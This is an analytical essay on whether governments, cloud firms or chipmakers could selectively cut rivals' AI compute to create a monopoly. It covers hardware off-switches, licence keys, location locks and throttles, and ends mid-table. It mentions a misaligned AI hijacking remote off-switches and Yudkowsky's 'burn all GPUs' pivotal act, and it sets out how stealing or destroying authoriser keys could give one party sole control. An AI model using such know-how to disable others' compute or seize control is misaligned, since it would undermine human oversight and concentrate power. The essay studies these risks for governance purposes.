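# Switching off rivals' computing power as a route to AI monopoly

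## The argument and the background it needs

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the hardware that supplies it. Frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the best current capability, can do very little without large amounts of compute. Researchers and governments have therefore come to treat compute as a point of control, including by switching it off when an AI system becomes dangerous. The same dependence underlies the argument that switching off other developers' hardware may create a monopoly, by leaving one party with the only frontier systems still running, even though nobody has taken over anyone's machines.

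In an invented case, four companies run frontier models when an AI system starts breaking into hospital and power-grid networks. For the first week, investigators cannot tell whose model is behind it. The government orders a halt, which shuts down three companies' machines. The fourth company's machines keep running because the agency in charge of the emergency relies on that company's model to hunt for the intruder. While the order stands, the fourth company is the only supplier of frontier systems to anyone, including the government. It gained this position without anyone stealing a model or sending soldiers into a data center, and the officials who signed the order may have been thinking only of safety.

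The three companies were subjected to denial, meaning that someone stopped them from using their compute without gaining the use of it. Seizure would mean taking control of their compute or their models to use them. Because the order left one developer running, the denial was selective, which is the kind that matters for monopoly.

### Training, running and the machines they need

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by passing huge quantities of data through the network, and takes more compute than any other step in building a model. After training, the developer can run the model on chips to answer users' questions. Engineers call each run an inference.

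One training run uses vastly more compute than one inference, but a popular service performs an enormous number of inferences. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judge that inference accounts for the majority of all AI compute, and they cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that put it at 90% of the company's workload. So when a developer loses its compute, its service stops at once and customers notice within a minute. Progress on its next model also stops, though the effect may not show for months. Turning off the chips does not erase the file that holds the existing model's weights, so the developer can start again as soon as it finds other chips to run the model on.

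The chips in question are processors built for AI workloads (AI chips), such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Developers link many of them, in one or more data centers, into clusters that work as one machine. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report that training a frontier system can take, for example, more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold every year over the preceding decade. A data center for work on this scale can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and draw over 100 megawatts of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of that size class existed in 2023.

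### Why anyone can control compute at all

Data, algorithms and trained weights, the other ingredients of AI, are information, so their owner cannot call back a copy once it gets out. Compute is physical, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make it governable. It is detectable, because a cluster that draws as much power as a town is difficult to hide, though an owner could try to bury one underground. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. It is excludable, because whoever physically holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it. Its production is also concentrated in a very small number of companies.

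Excludability is the property that matters most here. Nearly everyone who uses AI chips either owns them or rents time on them from a cloud company, and in both cases whoever holds the chip decides who may send it instructions. Cloud companies normally control access through software, but Sastry and colleagues point out that the cruder method of disconnecting the chip from the network or the power also works. They present this as good news for regulators, who can withhold compute from a reckless developer in a way that they could never withhold an algorithm. The monopoly argument starts from the same fact but concerns who else could withhold compute, and from whom.

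Several stages of the supply chain depend on one or a few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung held the rest. In figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, Nvidia's share of data-center GPU design was above 90%. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate compute rental. Those numbers are several years old, and by 2025 O'Gara and colleagues were describing a drift towards more variety in chip design, with Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all working on their own chips.

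Each of these companies is a chokepoint, a supplier that many depend on and that can therefore cut them off, though some can do so faster than others. A cloud company can lock out a tenant the same day, while TSMC can refuse to make new chips for a customer but has no way to stop the ones already running in data centers.

### The argument in five premises

The monopoly argument, spelled out, runs like this:

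1. Someone has, or will have, the means to deny other developers compute.
2. Those means are easier to get than control of the compute itself.
3. A crisis supplies the authority, or the excuse, to use them selectively.
4. Whoever is left running holds a monopoly.
5. The monopoly outlasts the crisis.

Unlike the other claims in the argument, the claim that denial is easier than seizure is not strictly needed for the conclusion. If someone can switch off rivals' computing power, does so selectively, and thereby creates a lasting monopoly, the monopoly exists whether or not seizure would have been harder. The comparison is a reason to worry about this route in particular. Most safeguards against a grab for AI power guard against theft and takeover, so if denial takes fewer people, less skill or a thinner legal pretext, they leave an easier route open.

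The remaining four premises do all have to hold, and that should temper anyone's confidence in the conclusion. Suppose a reader finds each of them fairly convincing and gives each a 70% chance, taking the earlier ones as true. The chance of all four holding is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The 70% is only an illustration, but the arithmetic is a fair warning about chains of plausible steps. (It cuts the other way as well: 24% would be an alarming figure for an outcome this bad.)

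The meaning of "monopoly" can also shift between the fourth premise and the fifth. In the invented case, the fourth company gets a service monopoly, which means it is temporarily the only party able to run and offer frontier AI. Its rivals still have their weights and staff, and they regain the use of their chips once the order lapses. To outlast the crisis, the service monopoly would have to turn into a development lead, measured by the time rivals would need to reach the leader's present capability. The most frightening versions of the argument end in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, by force if necessary. A week without competitors falls far short of that, and whether it would lead there depends on how fast AI is progressing at the time and what the leader does with the week.

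The argument also doesn't require a malicious actor, or even that whoever switches off the computing power be the one who gains the monopoly. Governments are the obvious holders of a switch, since they can give orders to everyone else. A single government could reach a large share of the world's computing power. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that place roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. Cloud companies can cut off their customers. According to Sastry and colleagues, most major developers of large models either belong to one of the three big cloud companies or have a compute partnership with one, so a cloud company often has a stake in a competitor of its customers. Chipmakers could hold a switch if they build one into their chips. Most AI developers can't directly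 stop each other's machines and would have to work through someone who can. Google is an exception because it is a frontier developer, a cloud company and a designer of AI chips.

A remote off-switch, meaning a mechanism in a chip or its firmware that stops the chip when permission lapses, could also end up with a holder nobody would choose. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers, or even a misaligned AI system (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend), could gain control of such a mechanism and use it to disable other people's computing infrastructure.

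### Where the worry comes from

This argument combines ideas from different people who were mostly writing about something else, so no single author should be held responsible for all of it.

Both the methods for cutting off rivals' computing power and the fear that they will be misused come from the literature on governing AI through compute. Sastry and colleagues broadly favour such governance and set out many ways to do it, but they list "potential for the abuse of power" among the downsides of remote enforcement, and write that compute governance could "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". They expect powerful actors, including corporations, to try to turn a regulator's authority over compute to their own ends. They add in a footnote that the companies at the chokepoints do not seem to use their existing leverage for political or ideological purposes, "though perhaps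 they will in the future". On that view, some of the means of denial already exist and go unused because the companies hold back.

O'Gara and colleagues repeat the warning in a more limited form. They say that if regulators have too much power to restrict the use of chips, centralised control has its own risks, such as hindering legitimate commercial activity. Gomes, an adviser in the government of Brazil's Federal District, comes closest to describing selective denial. He lists "suppression of commercial competitors" and politically motivated denial of compute among the purposes for which someone could co-opt hardware controls. He draws on a 2024 analysis by Vipra, which he says describes how a state that favours certain corporations could use such controls to shut down the ordinary business of others.

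O'Gara and colleagues cite Sastry and colleagues for this warning, and Gomes quotes them at length, so the three papers to a fair extent repeat one worry and provide less evidence than their number suggests. The worry also concerns what a mechanism would permit more than what anyone has done with one. The nearest real precedent in these papers is the American export controls of October 2022, which barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. The controls selectively denied access to computing power, but they applied to future purchases and left chips already in China running.

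The crisis and the lasting monopoly are ideas from other sources. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, argues that wars, pandemics and political instability weaken scrutiny, and that heads of state might then use emergency powers to rush AI systems into use with little oversight. That passage is about deploying AI, so applying it to orders that switch AI off is an extra step, but a small one, because weaker scrutiny in an emergency would affect both.

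The report is more direct about monopoly. It expects the number of frontier projects to shrink anyway, as training costs rise and governments consider merging projects for security. It also describes frontier AI as having many features of a natural monopoly, a market that tends towards one supplier because the upfront cost is massive and serving each further customer is cheap. A project with a large enough lead could prolong a temporary advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging rival projects. Selective denial could count as lobbying if the leader works through a regulator, or as sabotage if it bypasses one. The report's forecast depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, above all on AI that can do AI research and so speed up its own improvement. A head start of a few weeks is worth much less without that ability.

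### The case for being able to stop the machines

People who want an off-switch for AI hardware have serious reasons, and someone who reads only the monopoly argument will get a one-sided view of their position.

Sastry and colleagues start from the fact that weights are easy to copy. In most industries, regulators act on harmful uses of a product or make the manufacturer pay for the damage. They doubt that this would be enough for the most dangerous AI systems. A single copy of a model can run on fairly little hardware, and a thief who steals the weights can run it anywhere. Some harms, such as a novel pathogen, would be too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards. It is therefore safer to act earlier, while the model is still training on a cluster too big to hide. If a system is already doing damage, a regulator who can stop the chips remotely does not have to wait for a court case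 or send anyone to the site.

A mechanism in the chip could also be much more precise than export controls, which hit whole countries, including their hospitals and universities, because governments cannot see what a chip is doing once somebody has bought it. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that work only with an operating licence, a cryptographically signed permission that runs out after a set amount of computation, at which point the chip shuts down or slows. They suggest that governments might feel less need to extend export bans to more countries if such controls were in place.

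I think the monopoly argument most needs to address the part of the case about racing. Developers and states may cut corners on safety because each suspects the others of doing so. If everyone could verify that everyone else's chips would stop on a breach of the rules, each could hold back. Shared off-switches would then reduce the temptation to knock out a rival, since nobody would need to fear falling behind.

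Controls on nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. States have tracked uranium for decades, and some warheads have locks that open only when several authorised people act together. Sastry and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for compute, in which a very large training run would start only once several parties had approved it. They acknowledge that any chip-level enforcement is speculative and unproven, and they think remote disabling may be justified only where the expected harm is extremely high. They also recommend exempting consumer hardware, which is practicable because, by their estimate, data-center AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

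These arguments make a good case that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous AI system, but not that one party should hold that power alone or be able to leave some developers running. In the invented case, where the culprit was unknown, stopping all four clusters would have dealt with the emergency without leaving a monopolist. But it would also have shut down the model the agency was using to find the intruder. Sastry and colleagues want society to use the compute it can govern to build defences against the AI it cannot govern, and a government that takes this advice will have a defensible reason to leave one developer running during a crisis.

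## Why denying compute may take less than seizing it

The second premise of the monopoly argument is that stopping a rival's machines is easier than using them. Testing this requires distinguishing denial and seizure from two milder ways of holding a developer back. Hackers deny compute if they stop a data center's chips by disabling the cooling, while soldiers seize it if they occupy the data center and make its engineers run the model for the army.

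Degradation leaves a rival's machines running but makes them slower or their work worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how great powers might deter each other from racing to build superhuman AI, describes hackers who quietly interfere with a training run so that the finished model disappoints. Refusing future supply leaves the existing machines alone but blocks their replacements. *This Chip will Self-Destruct* (Kellerman) recalls an American measure of August 2020 against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, under which chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea risked losing access to American software and equipment if they kept supplying it. Either method can delay a rival by months, but the rival's service stays up, so neither makes anyone the only developer still running.

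### What it takes to use a rival's system

Someone who wants to use a rival's frontier system first needs control of the machines, either by holding the building or by being able to send the cluster instructions. Sending instructions requires credentials, the passwords and cryptographic keys that operators use to prove who they are. They also need the model's weights, and a copy is useless if the owner has encrypted it and keeps the key elsewhere. Finally, they need software that spreads the model across thousands of chips, passes users' requests to it and works around chips that fail.

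The system also needs people who know how to keep it running, and they can stall, make mistakes on purpose or resign. Forethought argues more generally that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through a society. It expects sufficiently advanced AI to remove that dependence by doing the work itself. If so, seizing a frontier system will become easier at about the time such systems become most worth seizing. Until then, a takeover takes time, which the owner can use to change the keys or go to court.

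An actor who wants only the rival's chips needs fewer of these things. A frontier developer has its own weights and software, so it needs only machines it can get into and keep running.

### What it takes to stop one

The rival also needs all of those things at the same time, so an attacker can stop the system by taking away any one of them. Using the system would require the attacker to acquire the whole set.

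Suppose a system depends on six components, an attacker has a 50% chance of capturing each one, and capturing a component is enough to disable it. If the six chances are independent, the attacker captures all six with probability 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, and at least one with probability 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98.4%. Real components are less independent, since someone with administrative control can often access the weights as well, and this brings the two figures closer together. Backups help the defender, but it would still take unusual circumstances to make capturing all six easier than disabling one.

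| | Seizing and using a rival's system | Denying it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The building, or the ability to send the cluster instructions | Control over one thing the cluster can't run without, such as power or cooling |
| Credentials | Operators' passwords and keys, valid for as long as the use lasts | None for a cut from outside; one powerful account for a cut from inside |
| Model weights | A complete copy in usable form | None |
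| Software | Everything that runs the model across the chips | None, or a tool that breaks it |
| Staff | Engineers willing to keep the system going | Whoever makes the cut |
| Time | Long enough to get the system working, then as long as the use lasts | Possibly minutes to stop it, then as long as the stoppage has to last |

The last row is less favourable to denial than the others because an owner can repair a cooling system, so the attacker may have to stop the same machines repeatedly.

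Hendrycks and his co-authors rely heavily on the "relative ease" of disabling a rival state's AI project. Their evidence is mostly about how hard such a project is to defend. Data centers above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. This is good evidence that denial is feasible for a state, but it doesn't establish that seizure is harder. Their example of an escalation ladder puts stealing a model's weights on the same rung as covertly degrading a training run, below openly attacking a data center. They also think that a single undisclosed software flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A thief who already owns a large cluster might therefore find it easier to copy a rival's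 model than to stop it, but the theft would leave the rival running and so would not produce a monopoly.

A government may be able to cut off access to AI models by order, without destroying anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, received at 5:21pm on 12 June 2026, that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. By the company's account, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern behind the order. Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* adds that Fable 5 had come out only three days earlier and that the company's other models stayed available.

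The decision shut off two models but left Anthropic its chips. Still, the officials needed no credentials, weights or engineers, because Anthropic switched the models off itself. The operation was easy because Anthropic was willing to obey the law, even though it publicly disagreed with the decision.

### Reaching every rival at once

Denying compute is still not an easy route to monopoly, because the attacker has to stop every rival. If its chance of success against each of the six components is only 10%, it has about a 47% chance of stopping one rival. Its chance of stopping three unconnected rivals is 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47, or about 10%. Seizing even one rival's compute would be far less likely, at one in a million.

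The most extreme case is a thought experiment about destroying every AI chip in the world. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broad abilities that could exceed any human's. He argues that the first developers of AGI would need to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs" (often retold as melting them), with tiny self-directed machines hunting down the chips wherever they were. Yudkowsky says that he doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would need.

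Burning all GPUs is pure denial, and if the burner spared its own chips, it would be selective denial on the largest possible scale. But Yudkowsky chose the example because it is so difficult. The machines would have to work in what he calls "an incredibly complicated open environment", and he thinks no AI weak enough to be safe could manage it. The attempt would also have to succeed more or less the first time, because people would notice a failure. Chip factories could make replacements unless the burner dealt with them as well. In his scenario, the burner already has the most powerful AI and is protecting a lead, whereas the monopoly argument depends on denial working for someone who doesn't have that lead yet.

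Reaching many rivals takes much less effort through something they all share. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how states do this with the networks of the world economy. New nodes in a network, such as banks, tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, so a few grow into hubs that everyone else finds hard to avoid. A state with power over a hub can read what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and can also cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect).

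Farrell and Newman's main case of the chokepoint effect is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used it. In February 2012 the US Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would let the government penalise SWIFT for continuing to serve Iranian institutions. The European Union banned such services in March, and SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks covered by the ban, including the central bank. The United States and the EU did not have to take over Iran's banks or know how to run them. Farrell and Newman argue that without a hub, the two could have closed only their own markets, and Iran's banks would have turned to partners elsewhere.

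To cut others off from a hub, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it, and laws and agencies that allow it to give the order. Farrell and Newman doubt that either the EU or the United States could easily have cut off Iran's banks alone. They think the EU would probably not have acted without American pressure, and the United States would have struggled against united European opposition. In their contrasting case, the internet, American companies and cables gave the United States an excellent position for surveillance. But it had few legal means of making those companies cut other countries off, because it had committed itself to keeping online commerce largely free of government control. It also saw an advantage in keeping the internet open.

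Kellerman applies the theory to AI chips. Because Nvidia dominates chip design, a feature it adds ends up in data centers almost everywhere. If the feature let American officials or companies disable chips remotely, he argues, it would transfer enormous power to the United States. An attacker with three unconnected rivals would then no longer have to succeed against each one separately, because all three would use the same supplier. The weak point, in Kellerman's view, is the assumption that American companies will keep dominating chip design, since China is working hard on alternatives.

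Using a chokepoint also encourages people to find a way around it. In 2018, when the United States again threatened SWIFT over Iran, Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, began to discuss separate European payment channels. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report from am.ee, quoted a similar reaction from Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, after the order to Anthropic. He said the pause raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

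Farrell and Newman's theory is about states putting pressure on other states and their companies, so it fits the monopoly argument less well when a state's targets are its own companies. If an American agency tried to stop three American developers and spare a fourth, the three could use their lawyers, employees and allies in Congress to resist from inside the American system in ways Iran's banks could not.

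### How a company gains when its rivals lose an input

A company can profit from harming a rival without acquiring anything the rival owns. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways to do this. In predatory pricing, a large company sells very cheaply until its competitors give up, and hopes to recover the losses later. It loses money faster than its victims because it sells more, and the later profits are uncertain. The second way, raising a rival's costs, avoids both problems. The rival cuts its output quickly, so the attacker can immediately raise its price or take more of the market, even if the rival never closes. This may also cost the attacker very little, since a compulsory product standard that it already meets can be enough to shut others out.

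In their model one dominant company competes with a fringe of small ones. The fringe sells as much as is worth its while at the going price, and the remaining demand goes to the dominant company. If the fringe's costs rise, it offers less at every price and more demand is left over. The dominant company gains if the price it can charge for its old output goes up by more than its own average cost. For small changes, the model implies that

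price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + ε / ((1 − s) × η)),

where marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, s is the dominant company's market share, ε measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and η measures how strongly the fringe increases supply when the price rises.

Suppose the dominant company has half the market, ε is 0.5 and η is 1. The divisor is then 2, so a $10 rise in the rivals' cost per unit raises the price by $5. The dominant company profits as long as its own average cost rises by less than $5. It can therefore gain from a measure that raises everyone's costs, provided that it raises the rivals' costs more. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, traces the idea to a 1968 paper by Oliver Williamson about wage bargaining. In Salop and Scheffman's summary of his analysis, an industry-wide wage agreement cost the dominant firms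 less than their smaller competitors, who relied more on labour. By the same logic, a leading AI developer might support a partial shutdown that idled some of its own chips.

Complete denial is the extreme case, because a developer without compute can't serve customers at any price. All the demand it used to meet is left for the developers still running. The closest historical parallel involves electricity, which data centers also need. Krattenmaker and Salop, in *Exclusion and Antitrust*, describe an allegation that in 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa paid electric utilities to withhold power from competing producers. Alcoa bought no electricity under those contracts, and on their account it paid for the ability to charge more for aluminium.

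Liebeler, criticizing the theory in a reply to Krattenmaker and Salop, points out that American courts had moved away from treating harm to a competitor as sufficient and wanted evidence of harm to competition in the market. The distinction matters for compute too, because a disabled developer's customers lose little if another supplier can take them on. The 1983 model also leaves out the fact that a developer can't serve its rivals' customers if its chips are already fully occupied. Such a developer can charge more, but much of the abandoned demand would go unmet.

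### When taking over is just as easy

The premise that denying compute takes less than seizing it is weaker for a government than the table suggests. Officials don't have to steal credentials or decrypt weights if they can order a company to run its model for them with its existing staff. Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and oppose, a "Monopoly strategy" along these lines, in which the United States would invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards national defence, and channel AI chips to one government project in the desert. A government could go further and nationalise the company, or do less and impose a compulsory contract. A paid contract might meet less resistance than a shutdown, since the company would keep its income and might keep serving its customers.

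A government still has to ask less of people when it shuts computing down than when it takes it over. Obeying a stop order takes little skill, and an inspector can see whether a cluster has stopped running. An order to work for the government requires months of skilled effort from people who may hate the project, and it is much harder to tell whether they are doing their best. A shutdown also needs a simpler justification. An official who wants to stop a system can say that it is dangerous, but one who wants to take it over must also explain why it would be safe in the government's hands. Denial is therefore probably easier for a government in a hurry, though the difference may be small for one with time and a compliant legislature.

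A cloud company that owns the data center already has physical and administrative control of the chips. If its contracts permit, it can end a tenant's job and give the same chips to its own researchers. Seizing the chips this way is technically hardly more difficult than denying them to the tenant. Seizing the tenant's model is harder if the tenant has encrypted the weights and kept the key.

The gap between denying compute and seizing it is widest for actors at a distance. A chipmaker with a working off-switch could stop chips in a building its employees had never entered, but it could not run anything on them. A foreign intelligence service that could damage a power supply would be in much the same position. The second premise therefore holds much better for these actors than for cloud owners and governments acting at home.

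### What denial leaves its user with

Denying rivals' compute may be worth less than seizing it, even where denial is easier. Suppose four developers have 25 units of compute each, and one of them removes its rivals one at a time by either seizing their compute or denying it.

| Rivals removed | Leader's compute after seizure | Leader's share of running compute after seizure | Leader's compute after denial | Leader's share of running compute after denial |
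|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25% | 25 | 25% |
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 33% |
| 2 | 75 | 75% | 25 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 100% | 25 | 100% |

Suppose a leader and three rivals each hold a quarter of all compute. Seizing one rival's compute gives the leader half of the total. Shutting down all three rivals' compute leaves the leader with everything still running, without adding a single machine. But denial achieves much less than seizure unless it stops every rival. Stopping one raises the leader's share only to a third, and if the leader stops two, the remaining rival still has as much compute as it does.

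A serious objection is that denial leaves the leader with the same 25 units, whereas seizure would add the rivals' capacity to its own. With no more chips than before, the leader trains its next model no faster, and its only advantage is the time its rivals lose. Seizing one rival's compute would double the leader's. O'Gara and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grows more than fourfold a year, so a doubling equals about six months of ordinary growth. A leader racing towards much more capable AI might well prefer those six months to a temporary lack of competitors.

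However, the leader could shut down its rivals' clusters first and buy them later. A stopped cluster earns nothing, but its owner still has to pay interest, rent and staff while newer chips reduce the value of the old ones. If the shutdown looks likely to last, the owner may have reason to sell or lease the idle machines. Buying one rival's cluster and restarting it would give the leader 50 of the 50 units running, and buying all three would give it 100 of 100. It would then have the same compute as after three seizures, but with a signed contract for each purchase. A court might find these sales harder to undo than a confiscation, even though the owners agreed to sell only because the shutdown had made their clusters useless to them.

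This route needs money and time. Owners would not sell a data center because of a one-week stoppage, and those who expected the order to lapse would borrow to get through it. Competition authorities might block the sale. Other buyers could also bid up the price if the shutdown applied only to particular developers, since a bank or a hospital chain could then use the chips legally. The leader would get a bargain mainly if the restriction applied to the chips themselves, whoever owned them, and only the leader could have it lifted.

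How the chips stopped also affects what they are worth to a buyer. Burnt-out chips are worth nothing, but a chip that stopped because its operating licence ran out can start again as soon as its new owner gets a valid one. Whoever issues the licences therefore also decides which buyers have a reason to bid.

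## How a chip could be switched off from a distance

Operating licences for AI chips exist so far only as designs. Petrie (2025) describes the most detailed one in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* and intends it for use against thieves, smugglers and reckless developers. For instance, if a frontier developer found that a common way of building AI produced dangerous systems, governments could quickly stop others from using it. Petrie doesn't discuss competition between developers, but almost all a licence requirement does is let whoever grants the licences stop other people's chips from running.

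### An allowance that runs down

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block performs some simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does so only while it has some usage allowance left. The allowance is a counter that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. It works like this:

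1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to an authoriser, probably by way of the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs that number with a private key, a secret code that nobody else has. The signed message is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one.
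4. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working until another licence arrives.

Each licence works with only one nonce, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. A nonce has 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different numbers, so the chance of a repeat is negligible.

The circuits are small. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates at roughly four transistors each, so Petrie puts a block at under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks this budget looks tight, because protection against physical attack also takes up space. Even several times as many transistors would be a small part of the chip.

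The large number of blocks is meant to make tampering hard. To unlock a chip, someone would have to defeat most of its blocks without damaging the work they do, and then repeat this on every chip. In most computer security, by contrast, an attacker needs only one weakness. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a billion dollars that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and he treats a hostile state as a harder case. Nobody has built such a chip, so these claims are based on the design and haven't been tested.

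### Stopping a rival by doing nothing

Petrie's design is a dead man's switch, like the pedal in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver's foot comes off it. The chip is off by default, so the authoriser can deny its use by leaving a request unanswered. Petrie rejects an ordinary kill switch, which works by sending a signal, because no signal can reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

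In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes that each block receives two licences a day. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each licence covers 12 hours of work at full speed, and renewals are spread evenly around the clock. If the authoriser stops signing at midnight, more than 8,000 chips will stop by 1 a.m., half of them by 6 a.m., and the last at noon. A training run that needs the whole cluster would be disrupted within the first hour, while a service for customers would lose capacity more gradually.

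The owner could stretch the allowance a little by running the chips more slowly. It counts operations, not hours, so a chip running at half speed would last twice as long. But the counter goes back to zero whenever the chip powers on, so a power cut of a few seconds, at any time after the authoriser stopped signing, would stop the entire cluster at once.

Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't shut everything down. With three-day licences, the average chip in the example would keep running for 36 hours and the last for 72. The length of the licence determines how fast an authoriser can stop a dangerous system and how long a developer has to ask a court to intervene.

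A refusal may also be hard to tell from a fault. Petrie's calculation uses a thousand blocks per chip, and at that number this cluster would need 200 million signatures a day. If the licences stopped arriving, the developer could not tell from its chips whether the signing service had crashed or fallen behind, or whether the authoriser was withholding them deliberately. An authoriser who wanted to hurt a rival could describe the stoppage as a technical problem for the first day or two. By contrast, the American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 came in a letter, and the company could reply to it in public.

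### Whoever has the key

Petrie treats who should authorise chips as outside the paper's scope, though a footnote suggests domestic regulators or countries that belong to an international agreement. He wants to prevent anyone from exploiting the blocks to stop legitimate use, but the countermeasures he describes protect the owner only from intruders. They don't stop an authoriser from refusing a licence for a bad reason, because the system is designed to let the authoriser refuse and the circuit has no way to check the reason.

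The private keys would need heavy protection. A thief with a copy could sign licences for any chip, but could not stop a rival's chips, because the real authoriser would go on signing. Destroying every copy would disable the chips for good. Someone who stole one copy and destroyed all the others would become the only authoriser, which is the position a would-be monopolist wants. Petrie's remedies include backing up the keys in several countries or regions, storing them in secure hardware, and using separate keys for different batches of chips. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together, although how well this protects a developer depends on how many parties must refuse before its chips stop.

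Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences that cover only certain model weights or approved workloads. An authoriser could then let a company keep running its present model but block the next one. It could also restrict a cluster to a single approved model, possibly a competitor's. This would go beyond denying computing power and towards seizing it, since the authoriser would be choosing what somebody else's machines do.

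### Firmware, location locks and throttles

The embedded off-switch needs new chips. Petrie earlier proposed putting the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip's hardware, and relying on security features that chips already have. He considers this the fastest way to build an off-switch with some hardware protection, but a skilled physical attack on a single weak point could defeat it.

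Ansari describes a related scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then have the raw processing power of 1,000 unrestricted ones. That might be enough to run a few small models, but the developer could no longer compete at the frontier. Intel uses a similar idea commercially in Intel On Demand, through which it sells the use of features already present in its processors.

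Firmware would also shift control towards the chipmaker. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already verifies signed firmware when it starts up, so adding a licence check to existing chips would probably require Nvidia's cooperation. Owners would have to install the update, and a developer that feared its rivals would have good reason to refuse.

A location lock would stop a chip from working if it left the area where its owner may use it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how to locate a chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip sends back proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond or less means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A late reply proves much less, because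 a busy network also causes delays.

Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that several dozen such servers would be enough and that the system would cost under $1 million over several years. They also describe "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. Such a chip would also be off by default, so this inexpensive network would give its operator a lot of power, because the operator could stop the chip by no longer answering it.

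Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that slow a chip by as much as the situation requires. They object to shutting down the whole chip because that also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. Using a simulator of Nvidia's A100, an older data-center GPU, they restricted different parts of the memory system during calculations typical of large language models. Cutting the capacity of the L2 cache, a fast memory shared by the whole chip, to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80% while the model processed a prompt, but had almost no effect while it generated an answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly had the opposite effect, reducing performance while the model generated an answer but barely affecting prompt processing. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, far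 less than a thousandth of a second.

A chip that has lost 80% of its performance does a fifth of the work, so a developer would need five times as many chips to serve the same customers. This would raise a rival's costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described, though it wouldn't remove the rival. Slowing the chips might also be harder to prove than shutting them down, since customers would notice only that the service had become slow.

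Ma and Forzani leave open who would trigger throttling, but they mention a signed command from a trusted outside authority as one possibility. They point out that people might try to block the command. If someone succeeded, the chip would keep running at full speed, which is an important difference from licensing.

| Mechanism | Effect on the chip | If no message arrives | State of development in 2026 |
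|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | Stops essential circuits | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | Design |
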